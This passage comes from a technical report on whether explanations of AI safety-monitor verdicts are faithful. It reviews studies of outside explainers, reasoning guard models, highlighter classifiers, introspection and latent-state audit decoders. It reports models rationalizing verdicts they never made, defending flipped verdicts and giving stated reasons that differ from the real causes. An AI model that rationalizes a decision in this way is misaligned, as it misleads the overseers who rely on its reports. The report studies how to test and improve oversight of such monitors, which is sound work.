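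Kroeger and colleagues also tried this on a small text classifier, a one-layer network that labelled reviews as positive or negative. They showed GPT-4 examples of words removed from a review and how each removal changed the classifier's output. On one set of reviews, removing the words that GPT-4 ranked highest changed the output about 35% more than removing random words did. For the words that LIME ranked highest, the difference was 30% with the same number of classifier reruns and about 41% with many more. Detailed instructions in the prompt raised GPT-4's gain over random words from about 10% to 30% on Yelp reviews but lowered it on the other two sets.

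A one-layer text classifier is fairly similar to a fast monitor, so this result is encouraging for operators who are willing to rerun their monitors. It is no evidence for the plain set-up, in which the explainer gets no reruns.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested that set-up on two classifiers that predict whether a borrower will default. One was a logistic regression, which multiplies each of 24 features by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so each feature's contribution to the score is known exactly. The other was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For XGBoost, the researchers calculated the contributions with SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its features.

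The explainers received the borrower's data, the classifier's predicted probability and the loan's outcome. They had to name the four features that contributed most to the prediction. Picking four of the 24 features at random would find 16.7% of the top four on average. The table gives the average share each explainer found over about 500 loans.

| Explainer | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
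|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Without worked examples, the explainers did about as well as guessing in three of six cases and clearly worse in the other three. An explainer can score 6.4% only if it has firm ideas about what matters in lending that differ from what the classifier uses. Geng and colleagues think the explainers relied on general knowledge of credit risk, much as an explainer of a safety monitor would rely on the policy.

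Part of the shortfall may come from how the explanations were scored. The researchers ranked the logistic regression's features by weight times value. Unless the values are first centred on the average, a feature that is large for every borrower can rank high without distinguishing this borrower from the rest. An explainer that sensibly named what was unusual about the borrower would then score lower.

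Two worked examples helped more with the logistic regression than with XGBoost, probably because the regression's weights are the same for everybody, so the explainer can learn something about the next borrower from the first two. XGBoost's reasons vary more from case to case. When the prompt contained the correct ranking, all three explainers copied it with only one error in 3,000 answers, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Months" instead of "Years" in a feature name.

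All three explainers are now older models. Newer ones may be better at guessing how classifiers behave, but in this set-up they would receive the same inputs and be subject to the same limit.

A similar test is easy to run on text. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares the words in language models' explanations with the words that simple linear classifiers weight for or against a label. The models were explaining their own predictions, so the overlap does not measure faithfulness, as the paper acknowledges. If the models had been given the linear classifiers' verdicts to explain, the same comparison would have measured faithfulness directly, because those classifiers base their verdicts on the word weights.

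### The industrial-control study

The most complete deletion test of an explanation written for a fixed verdict is probably Kong and colleagues' study of Modbus, a protocol that power-grid equipment uses to exchange measurements and commands. They turned each message into a string of six tokens: its direction, the command code, the device it addressed, a range for its length, a range for the time since the previous message, and an error code.

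One call to GPT-4o labelled each string "normal" or "critical", with about 98% accuracy on two public datasets. A second call received the string and the label, but not the first call's one-sentence rationale, and could not change the label. It copied the tokens that supported the label and proposed one token change that should reverse it. Kong and colleagues then edited the strings accordingly and ran the first call again.

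| Edit to the string | Result counted | All verdicts | "Critical" verdicts | "Normal" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the cited tokens | label stays the same | 95.64% | not given | not given |
| Remove the cited tokens | label flips | 73.15% | 95.27% | 44.19% |
| Make the proposed change | label flips | 23.43% | not given | not given |

The removal percentages are consistent with a sample of 298 verdicts, 169 critical and 129 normal. With that many verdicts, the gap between critical and normal verdicts is far too large to be chance.

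The gap makes sense because a critical verdict usually depends on a specific token, such as a rare command code. Without that token, the rest of the string looks ordinary and the label flips. A normal verdict depends on the absence of anything alarming. If the explainer cites two ordinary tokens and the tester removes them, the remaining four are ordinary too. Some of the flips that did occur may be artefacts, since the prompt told GPT-4o to treat malformed command codes as critical, and a string with no command code might count as malformed. An explainer for a safety monitor is probably also more likely to find the cause of a block than the cause of a pass, and nearly all first-stage decisions in a cascade are passes.

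It also makes the 95.64% less impressive than it looks. Almost any selection of tokens from an ordinary string is still ordinary, so nearly all selections pass this test when the verdict is normal.

When Kong and colleagues removed one token the explainer had cited, GPT-4o's stated confidence fell by an average of 0.084. The average fall was 0.148 when they removed two cited tokens and 0.200 when they removed three. We would expect this pattern if the explainer had found the right tokens, but also if removing any tokens disturbs the classifier. They report no control in which they removed random tokens, so these results do not separate the two explanations.

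A control could matter on strings this short because removing three of the six tokens at random would often change the verdict. Random removal would break a verdict that depends on one token 50% of the time, one that needs two tokens together 80% of the time, and one that needs three 95% of the time. The 95.27% for critical verdicts is therefore good evidence if most of those verdicts depended on one token, but hardly any evidence if most needed three. The 44.19% for normal verdicts may be no better than chance under any of these assumptions.

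The control would have cost less than nine dollars at the prices Kong and colleagues give. There are 20 ways to choose three tokens from six, so testing every one for 298 verdicts would have taken 5,960 calls.

The single change that the explainer said would reverse the verdict is the part of the explanation a user would most want, because it tells them what to do differently. That change reversed the verdict less than a quarter of the time, so a reader who trusted it would usually have been wrong. In some of the failures, perhaps no single change would have worked, because two or three tokens each justified the label on their own.

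The study is a favourable test of explanation after the fact for two reasons. First, GPT-4o was explaining a verdict from another GPT-4o call, so whatever made a token look suspicious in the first call probably did the same in the second. Second, there were only six tokens to choose from, so an explainer that cited three at random would include any given token half the time, compared with 3% of the time for a given word in a 100-word message.

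The study therefore does not test whether a reasoning model can explain a small classifier. Kong and colleagues could have tested this, because they also trained DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on the same strings for comparison. GPT-4o could have explained DistilBERT's labels, and the same edits would have shown how far the scores fell when the explainer and the classifier were different models. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, which may be the easiest of those still missing on this question.

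### Does an explainer defend a wrong verdict?

Another test is to give the explainer a false verdict. If it justifies the false verdict as readily as a true one, its explanations carry little information about either verdict.

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 write two explanations for each of 100 tweets, one for why it was hateful and one for why it was not. When asked to explain why a tweet that called for a ban on Nazis was hateful, GPT-3 wrote that the tweet downplayed the severity of Nazi ideology. Paid raters then scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness.

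| Tweet | Explanation for "hateful" | Explanation for "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Not hateful | 3.37 | 3.03 |

GPT-3 defended hateful tweets as harmless poorly. But for harmless tweets, the raters found the false explanation that they were hateful more persuasive than the correct one. Half of those harmless tweets were somewhat contested, because one of their three original labellers had called them hateful, and some contained slurs. The result is still relevant, because contested messages with ugly words are the kind that a fast monitor flags by mistake.

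GPT-3 is an old model, and its prompt gave it no way to object. Some newer models do object when they can. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 language models choose the better chatbot reply in each of 200 pairs and give reasons. The next prompt calmly named the other reply as the model's choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models went along with the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases, justifying a choice they had not made. People did much worse on a similar test, in which 50 participants failed to notice 91% of the swapped choices.

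Some of the models seem to have caught the error by looking back at their own reasons. When Wu limited the first answer to a bare label, four models became significantly easier to fool, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. Six models stayed nearly perfect either way. Models were also more likely to accept a false claim when their first preference had been weak.

A model explaining a fast monitor's verdict has less information for checking that verdict than any of these models had. It never made the decision, so it has no earlier choice to compare with the verdict in the prompt, and the monitor recorded no reasons for it to read. It can reject a false verdict only if the message makes the verdict implausible, which is least likely in borderline cases.

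Some evidence suggests, however, that an explainer may not be especially biased towards the monitor's verdict if the prompt makes clear that the monitor made it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a language model tends to stick with an answer it has already given, but that this bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model. The model in that experiment was free to give a different answer, though, whereas a request for an explanation usually treats the verdict as settled.

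A prompt's wording can matter more than attribution. In another of Wu's conditions, the prompt correctly named the model's choice but pressed the model to change it, and the typical model did so about 91% of the time. An explainer that reads a user's angry appeal next to the blocked message may be similarly swayed against the verdict.

Developers of safety classifiers already use a version of this test for quality control. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), researchers had a language model explain each prompt under two opposite assumptions, that it was safe and that it was unsafe. They discarded the model's word-level explanations whenever it accepted the false assumption.

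None of these experiments measured how often an explainer defends a real monitor's false verdicts, but the invented cascade shows why that rate matters. The cascade blocked 1,402 exchanges, 902 of them correctly. If the explainer writes a convincing justification for 98% of the correct blocks and 90% of the 500 wrong ones, it convincingly justifies 1,334 blocks, of which 884 are correct. Reading a convincing justification should then raise a reviewer's confidence that a block was correct only from 64% to 66%.

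An operator could measure both rates by flipping some verdicts at random before asking for explanations. The prompt should allow the answer "I can't find a good reason for this verdict", or the test will measure only obedience. An explainer that rejects every flipped verdict has shown that it understands the policy, but it could still give the wrong reason for every verdict the monitor actually made.

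### The case for asking anyway

The best argument for this set-up, which has little to do with faithfulness, is that the explainer is often a far more capable model than the monitor and has time to read the whole exchange and think about it. For a user appealing a block, a good judgement about whether the message broke the rules may be more useful than an accurate report that two words pushed a score over a threshold.

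The quality of that judgement depends on the task. On one of Kong and colleagues' datasets, GPT-4o caught 96.3% of critical messages and DistilBERT, a small classifier, caught 87.9%, so checking with GPT-4o would have exposed many of DistilBERT's misses. On the other dataset, GPT-4o mislabelled 1.8% of messages, about five times DistilBERT's rate of 0.35%.

Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between families of models and found that an outside model's explanation can help a reader predict the behaviour of the model that made the decision. But that model's own explanations helped slightly more, even when the outside model was stronger.

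That experiment favoured outside explainers more than the plain set-up does. Each outside model that Mayne and colleagues used explained its own answer, which happened to match the other model's, so there are no results for questions on which the two disagreed. Both were also large language models, which learn from similar text and may well reason in similar ways. A small classifier or a linear probe has less in common with its explainer, so an outside explanation would probably help less.

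### If the explainer judges before it sees the verdict

An operator can get a second opinion that doesn't rationalize the monitor's verdict by hiding that verdict from the explainer until it has given its own. The explainer reads the message and the policy, writes down its evidence and gives its verdict. The system then reveals what the monitor decided.

There is fairly good evidence that the order matters. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries and their content was the same, but labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older summarising program. After each judgement, the researchers swapped the labels and asked again. Judges that had simply picked a winner changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time,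 although the summaries had not changed.

In the alternative procedure, the judge first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations to support each note. The system then locked the notes, and the judge had to score the summaries from the notes alone. These judges changed their verdict only 5% to 22% of the time.

Some of this stability comes from ties. With the labels hidden, the judges with locked notes called 82% to 94% of the near-identical pairs a tie, which left them less to revise. But ties can't explain all of it, because a third group of judges, who considered the same four criteria without locking anything, also called most pairs a tie (roughly 71% to 84%) and still changed their verdict 76% to 82% of the time. Committing to the evidence seems to have mattered more than working through the criteria.

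Tapwal and colleagues also report that misleading labels greatly changed the explanations even when the verdict stayed the same, which would be direct evidence of rationalization. But the distances they report between explanations are hard to believe. They range from 0.75 to 0.81 for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, while two unrelated texts would normally score about 0.5. The results on changed verdicts are easier to trust, although they have no margins of error and come from small models on a task very different from safety monitoring.

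An explainer may be able to infer a safety monitor's verdict even when the prompt doesn't state it. If the operator consults the explainer only about blocked messages, the request itself reveals the verdict. To hide it, the operator has to include messages that the monitor passed, in a proportion that makes the verdict hard to guess. The prompt must also leave out the score, the user's appeal and any later turns that mention the block.

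Suppose the explainer then judges the student's caffeine question blind. It notes that the question refers to a table in a lab handout, finds no sign of intent to harm anyone, and gives the verdict "safe". The monitor's verdict was "unsafe", and this disagreement is itself useful because it sends the case to a person. In the plain set-up, the explainer would have written about intent to cause harm, and nobody would have known that a capable model, judging independently, found the question safe.

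If the two verdicts agree, the operator can show the user the explainer's reasons, as long as the notice attributes them to the explainer. "A second system reviewed your message independently and also found that it broke our rules, for these reasons" can be true, but "We blocked your message for these reasons" is still a guess about the monitor's reasons.

The engineer who has to fix the false alarm learns from the blind opinion only that there is one. To find the cause, the operator reveals the verdict and asks the explainer to list possible triggers, such as "lethal dose", the mention of rats and the phrase "how to work out". The operator then reruns the monitor with each of them replaced, on its own and together with the others. Even with one of the larger guard classifiers, 16 reruns take less than a second and a half. The explainer's guesses don't have to be faithful for this to work,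 as long as the real cause is on the list.

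## Is the explanation more faithful when the monitor explains itself?

A guard model that writes its own explanation has two possible advantages over an outside explainer. Reasons it writes before its verdict can help produce that verdict. If it writes them afterwards, it still has the weights that produced the verdict and can draw on the same activations. Linear probes and most small text classifiers can't generate text, so these advantages are almost entirely limited to guards built on language models.

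### Reasons before the verdict

GuardReasoner, the slowest guard to reach a verdict in the timings given earlier, writes its reasons first. If $x$ is the exchange, $r$ the reasons and $y$ the verdict, the model generates them with probability

$$P(r, y \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

The last term contains both $x$ and $r$, so the reasons can influence the verdict, but the model can also base its verdict on the exchange alone.

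The training in *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did little to make the guard's reasons faithful. The researchers started from existing collections of labelled exchanges that came without reasons. They gave GPT-4o each exchange with its correct label and had it write the steps in between, which produced about 461,000 steps for 127,544 examples. Each rationale therefore justifies a verdict GPT-4o was given rather than one it reached. In a second stage, the researchers sampled several answers to the same exchange and trained the guard to prefer those with correct labels. Neither stage rewarded a rationale for matching what the guard based its decision on.

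The study's evidence on explanations is about how useful they are to people. Three annotators saw the 8-billion-parameter guard's predictions and explanations while relabelling the test items it had apparently got wrong. With the corrected labels, the guard's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92. Some of the original labels were surely mistaken, and the explanations helped the annotators find them. But an explanation can persuade an annotator that a label is wrong without describing how the guard reached its decision.

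The reasons a monitor writes can affect its verdict and still omit the most important cause. If GuardReasoner received the student's caffeine question, the words "lethal dose" might lead it to write that the user intends to harm someone, and that sentence might lead it to write "harmful". The sentence would be a real cause, since deleting it would change the verdict, but the engineer would not learn from it that the words "lethal dose" had led to both.

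### What happens without the reasons

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested whether training a guard to write reasons improves its verdicts. Na trained two copies of a small language model on GuardReasoner's training data, using the same schedule. One copy was trained to write the reasons and then the verdict, and the other to write only the verdict. Liu, Gao and colleagues had made a similar comparison, with very different results. The table gives average F1 scores.

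| Comparison | Starting model | Labels only | Reasons, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 74.71 | 81.01 |
| Liu, Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 67.48 | 83.34 |
| Na | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 81.42 | 81.35 |
| Na | T5-base, 220 million parameters | 80.02 | 72.97 |

The two studies nearly agree about the 1-billion-parameter guard that writes reasons, but differ by almost seven points on the one that doesn't. Na's figure is probably fairer, because the label-only guard in the earlier comparison got worse as it got bigger, which suggests something went wrong in its training. REALGUARD also found differences of less than one point when the rationales were removed from GuardReasoner at 3 and 8 billion parameters.

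Na also trained LeanGuard, a text classifier with 395 million parameters, on the labels alone. It scored 82.90, slightly above the released GuardReasoner models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Na concludes that reasoning doesn't measurably help at 3 billion parameters either, but this is based on comparing LeanGuard with a model of a different design, so the REALGUARD result is better evidence at that size.

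Equal accuracy is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems. It shows that a guard can reach good verdicts without writing reasons, but a guard that has learned to write them might still depend on them. Similarly, two guards with the same F1 might disagree about many individual messages.

Na therefore had the reasoning guard itself write its reasons again several times, and the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na takes this as a sign that the guard has effectively decided before it starts writing. But the guard may instead have written similar reasons each time and followed them. The majority vote also hides some variation, since one dissenting answer in five doesn't change the result.

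For the second test, Na trained a linear probe on the guard's activations at the moment of the verdict and applied it to activations from earlier in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that the exchange was harmful was about 0.67 both at an early token and at the verdict. This is fairly good evidence that the guard has a usable estimate of harm before it has written much. It doesn't show that the verdict comes from that estimate, and an average can stay flat while individual scores move in both directions.

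A more direct test is to alter the model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with general language models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. With a guard model, a tester could replace "the question refers to a lab handout" with "the user wants to poison a colleague" and let the model finish. If it still wrote "unharmful", the reasons would have had little influence on the verdict. No published study seems to have done this with GuardReasoner, although it would only require editing the reasoning and running the model again.

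One of Na's other results hints that the reasons do have some effect. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless items, the reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful ones and LeanGuard caught 44.8%. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so rank doubtful cases poorly. The scores probably cluster because a model that has just written several sentences about the harm in a request is nearly certain to write "harmful" next. If so, the logged score would mostly reflect the rationale, and an incident reviewer couldn't use it to tell whether the message had been a close call.

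### Reasons after the verdict

ThinkGuard and YuFeng-XGuard write the verdict first:

$$P(y, r \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, y)$$

The first term doesn't contain the rationale $r$. The guard chose its label before writing the rationale, so the rationale can't have caused the label. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) says that the guard's explanations "expose the underlying reasoning process". It also calls the explanation a justification of the classification, which is more accurate.

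A rationale written afterwards could still be a correct report. As a language model writes each new word, it draws on activations from the text before it, including those that led to the verdict. An outside explainer has nothing comparable. Whether the guard uses this information to explain itself depends on its training, and Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, trained theirs to minimise

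$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} = -\sum_t \log P(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, y)$$

where $c_t$ is the $t$-th token of a reference explanation. GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote these references from the exchange and the correct label, without any access to the guard. The loss falls as the guard gets better at reproducing what those models would write.

Suppose the guard's verdicts on questions about doses depend on the words "lethal dose", while the reference explanations cite the user's intent. Training then rewards the guard for citing intent, so it learns to imitate an outside explainer. Training doesn't specifically reward it for using the activations that might have revealed the real trigger. YuFeng-XGuard's rationales also came from larger language models, and a second model checked them for accuracy and coherence.

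Training on reasons may still improve the verdicts. ThinkGuard averaged an F1 of 74.8 across four benchmarks, compared with 72.3 for the same starting model trained only on labels. The label-only version scored higher on BeaverTails, the source of the training data (83.7 against 82.3), but ThinkGuard scored higher on ToxicChat (63.5 against 56.0). ThinkGuard writes its explanation after its label, so any benefit must have come from how training changed the weights. Perhaps learning to write about intent makes a guard's labels depend more on intent, which would make its explanations match its decisions more closely. A higher F1 is not evidence of that, because the weights could have improved in many other ways.

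YuFeng-XGuard's explanation can also contradict what the service did. The guard's first token names a risk category, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. The service treats the message as unsafe only if the score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for replies in their tests. Suppose the guard labels a reply "dangerous weapons" with a confidence of 0.6. The service lets the reply through because 0.6 is below 0.8. If an auditor later asks for the explanation, the guard continues from its first token and explains why the reply is dangerous. The explanation doesn't mention that the reply passed because its score was below the threshold.

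The flipped-verdict test is easy to run on a verdict-first guard. The tester replaces the guard's label with the opposite one, lets the guard continue, and checks whether it generates an equally fluent justification for the new label.

### One model with two modes

NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning is a guard with a fast mode, which gives only the verdict, and a reasoning mode. An operator could run the fast mode on live traffic and the reasoning mode when somebody appeals. Both modes use the same weights, but the fast mode computes its verdict directly from the message, without the text that the reasoning mode writes before computing a new verdict. The reasons in that text could have caused only the second verdict, so they don't explain how the guard reached the first.

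An auditor should therefore first ask how often the two verdicts differ, and no rate seems to have been published for Nemotron. The rate can be very high, as results show for Qwen3, a general language model with a thinking mode that can be switched off. The YuFeng-XGuard paper reports Qwen3's recall, the share of violations it caught, in each mode under safety policies with new or altered rules. The last column gives the minimum share of violations on which the two modes disagree. If one mode catches 86% of violations and the other 32%, they must disagree on at least 54%.

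| Model and test | Recall, thinking off | Recall, thinking on | Least possible disagreement on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, new e-commerce rules | 32% | 86% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, widened or narrowed rules | 4% | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B, new e-commerce rules | 72% | 91% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B, widened or narrowed rules | 95% | 96% | 1% |

A guard trained for both modes would probably give conflicting verdicts much less often, especially on familiar kinds of harm. Even so, these figures show that the same weights can't be assumed to give the same verdict in both modes. An operator should run the reasoning mode without giving it the first verdict, then compare the two. If the verdicts differ, the reasons can't explain the original decision. Even if they match, the reasons belong to a second verdict from a closely related source, which may or may not have been based on the same words.

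In October 2026 Anthropic described a related self-assessment, in which the model that held the conversation also judges it and returns a structured judgement with a one-sentence reason. Anthropic's detection figures of 78% and 94% measure agreement with a stronger classifier's judgements, so they don't show whether the reasons are accurate.

Whether the monitor's stated reason is faithful depends largely on what the training rewarded. If the monitor was rewarded only for agreeing with the stronger classifier, it could have given any reason and still earned the reward, as long as its judgement was right. Rewarding the reason as well could have made it more faithful, but only if somebody checked it against reruns or other evidence of what had influenced the judgement. Rewarding reasons that a grader found convincing would have made them more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

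### A built-in highlighter

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* presents LEG, a small text classifier that highlights words instead of writing sentences. One network processes the prompt, and two small output layers use its activations, one to give the verdict and the other to label each word as safe or unsafe. Neither layer receives the other's result, so the verdict and the highlights can't have caused each other and are related only through the shared activations.

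The second layer learned from word labels that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so it was trained to mark the words that GPT-4o-mini would mark. In the study's main comparison, LEG's highlights matched GPT-4o-mini's labels on one dataset with an F1 of 79.6. Two standard methods applied to a similar classifier, LIME and SHAP, scored 31.7 and 45.9, and the researchers conclude that explaining a classifier afterwards is less effective. However, LIME and SHAP estimate which words affected the classifier, so a faithful method would score badly here if the classifier relied on words that GPT-4o-mini did not mark.

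The researchers also ran a deletion test, which is better evidence. They masked the words LEG had marked as unsafe, starting with the highest-confidence ones, and reran the classifier. The table gives F1 scores for the largest version, trained and tested on the same dataset each time.

| Dataset | Full prompt | One word masked | Two masked | Three masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 |
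| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 56.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |

On AEGIS2.0, many verdicts clearly depended on one or two highlighted words. On WildGuardMix, the classifier still did well without the top three words, so most of its verdicts there must have had support from other words. That dataset includes prompts written to evade filters, in which the evidence of harm may be spread over many words. To measure how much the choice of words mattered, a tester would have to mask the same number of randomly chosen words, the control that Basu and Chakraborty use.

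An auditor can test LEG's highlights without interpreting them, which is a practical advantage over a written rationale. If LEG blocked the student's question and highlighted "lethal", the auditor could mask that word and rerun the classifier to see whether it had been decisive. To test a sentence about intent, the auditor would first have to work out how to edit the question.

### Do models have better access to their own workings?

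The case for self-explanation assumes that a model can report on itself better than an outsider can, but early evidence was discouraging. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased models towards certain answers, for instance by showing them worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the models generally rationalized their choices without mentioning the bias. These models had not been trained to report such influences, so the study did not show whether they could learn to.

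The optimistic view, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the privileged access hypothesis, is that a suitably prompted or trained model can use information about its own computation that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. Testing this requires comparing the model with an outsider that gets the same training and evidence.

Li, Guo and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen3-8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded Qwen's answers with and without it. Then they trained two explainers, a copy of Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer and what the new answer would be. In a second task, the explainers predicted what would happen if the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations with activations from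 a different sentence. The table gives the share of predictions that were completely correct.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing the hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made the biggest difference. Before training, Qwen predicted that the hint had mattered in only 8.6% of cases, when it had mattered in about half. Training raised its score on hints by 74.5 points, and the outsider scored 25.3 points below that level. The guard models described above were never trained to make their rationales match the result of a rerun, so they are probably closer to the bottom row than to the top one.

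The remaining 25 points look like privileged access, but similarity between the models could also produce them. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what individual features in Llama-3.1-8B's activations respond to, and a judge model scored the descriptions against reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, and its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate between the two models' activations. A different model can therefore explain the features about as well as the model itself, as long as it represents things in nearly the same way.

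Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about self-knowledge in general. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that, in a study of judgements about language, models seemed better at reporting on themselves largely because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model.

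*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the same point about models that learn to describe their own activations. It argues that their advantage comes from the architecture, because an outsider has to learn a translation first. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position: it accepts that models have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but doesn't treat their success at predicting themselves as evidence that they observe their own processing.

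A model can describe itself correctly without any inside information. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their output is. After writing a sentence, a model can sometimes report its own temperature correctly. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a follow-up in which a different model, given the same prompt and sentence, did just as well by judging the style of the text. Similarly, a monitor that correctly reports reacting to "lethal dose" may have inferred this from the message, as any reader could.

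Mayne and colleagues found a slight advantage for a model's own free-form explanations. Part of this advantage could come from the private reasoning that many of the models wrote before answering, but they also found it in the Gemma 3 family, whose models write no such reasoning.

Li and colleagues' hint task covers only one kind of influence, which the researchers planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied ordinary behaviour instead, using an automated investigator that looks for surprising answers and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

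Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. The training helped with new cases, prompts from a new source and even planted hints, which it hadn't included. These gains alone don't show privileged access, and Karvonen and colleagues don't imply that they do. Training models to write open-ended explanations, which are what an auditor would read, gave weaker and mixed results.

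An insider's advantage probably depends on the task. Whether a hint changes an answer depends heavily on how sure the model was without it, which an outsider can't tell from the question. In the function example, however, an outsider can see the misleading names. If this is right, a guard would have an advantage in explaining borderline verdicts, where a phrase changes the verdict only because the rest of the message already scored near the threshold. An operator could give an outside explainer much of that advantage by logging the guard's score and including it in the explainer's prompt.

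For an operator, then, training the explainer on reruns of the guard matters more than which model writes the explanation. Li and colleagues' figures suggest that an outside model with that training would do far better than a guard without it. Collecting the data would be quick, since a label-only guard takes well under a tenth of a second per message and could process 100,000 edited messages in less than three hours. For a single appeal, the operator can make the edit and run the guard again, so no prediction is needed.

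## Can the reasons be read from the monitor's internal states?

Rerunning a monitor on an edited message shows whether that edit affects the verdict, but it doesn't produce a readable explanation, and the tester has to guess which edits to try. Several research groups are therefore trying to translate the monitor's latent states, the vectors of numbers it computes internally on the way to a verdict, directly into text. A model trained to turn these states into a readable explanation on request is an audit decoder.

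An audit decoder can read the monitor's internal states, which an outside explainer can't see. In the earlier example, ten operators' classifiers blocked the same caffeine question for different reasons. The classifiers' internal states would have differed, so an explainer that could read them could in principle identify all ten reasons correctly.

### How REALGUARD decides and explains

Liu and colleagues first presented REALGUARD in August 2026, under the name LatentGuard. It handles an exchange in these steps:

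1. The guard reads the user's request and the assistant's reply.
2. Instead of writing a rationale, it takes the vector from which it would normally choose its next word and feeds that vector back in as the next input. Each round produces one latent state.
3. After each round, the guard computes the probability that its reasoning is finished. It stops when that probability passes 0.7, or after six rounds. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 1.61 rounds.
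4. The guard writes three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply refuses it, and whether the reply is harmful.
5. If somebody asks for an audit, a separate language model with 1 billion parameters receives the text of the exchange, the latent states and a marker for the label it has to explain. This model is the audit decoder, and it writes the explanation.

The decoder never receives the labels, so it can't just justify a verdict named in its prompt. However, its explanation can still support a verdict that the guard didn't give.

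These states need little storage. If each one holds 4,096 numbers at two bytes per number, six of them take up about 49 kilobytes, compared with the 750 megabytes estimated earlier for all the activations in a 2,000-token exchange. An operator could save them for every decision instead of recomputing them for an appeal.

However, the latent states are only part of the decision basis. The guard chooses its labels $v$ with probability

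$$P(v \mid x, H)$$

where $x$ is the exchange and $H$ is the sequence of latent states. Because $x$ is still there, the words "lethal dose" can affect the label without passing through $H$, and even a perfect translation of $H$ would miss that influence. The 8-billion-parameter label-only guard described earlier, which has no latent states, had a mean F1 of 82.95, compared with 85.02 for the full REALGUARD. A guard can evidently get most verdicts right from the text alone, though this one may still depend on its latent states.

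### What the judge model accepted

Liu and colleagues scored the explanations using Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model, as a judge. Given an explanation and the exchange, the judge accepted the explanation if it was broadly consistent with the exchange and offered enough support for a judgement about the label in question. In a separate call, the judge tried to recover the correct label from the explanation.

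| What the decoder received | Accepted, 3B guard | Accepted, 8B guard | Label recovery F1, 3B | Label recovery F1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and latent states | 86.45% | 87.73% | 83.87 | 83.86 |
| Text only (one decoder for both guards) | 83.75% | 83.75% | 82.25 | 82.25 |
| Latent states only | 38.13% | 58.95% | 81.42 | 82.07 |

The text-only decoder has no information about either guard, so if the smaller guard blocks a message and the larger one allows it, the decoder explains both decisions from the same input. The judge still accepted 83.75% of its explanations, so an explanation can usually be accepted without containing any information about the guard's decision.

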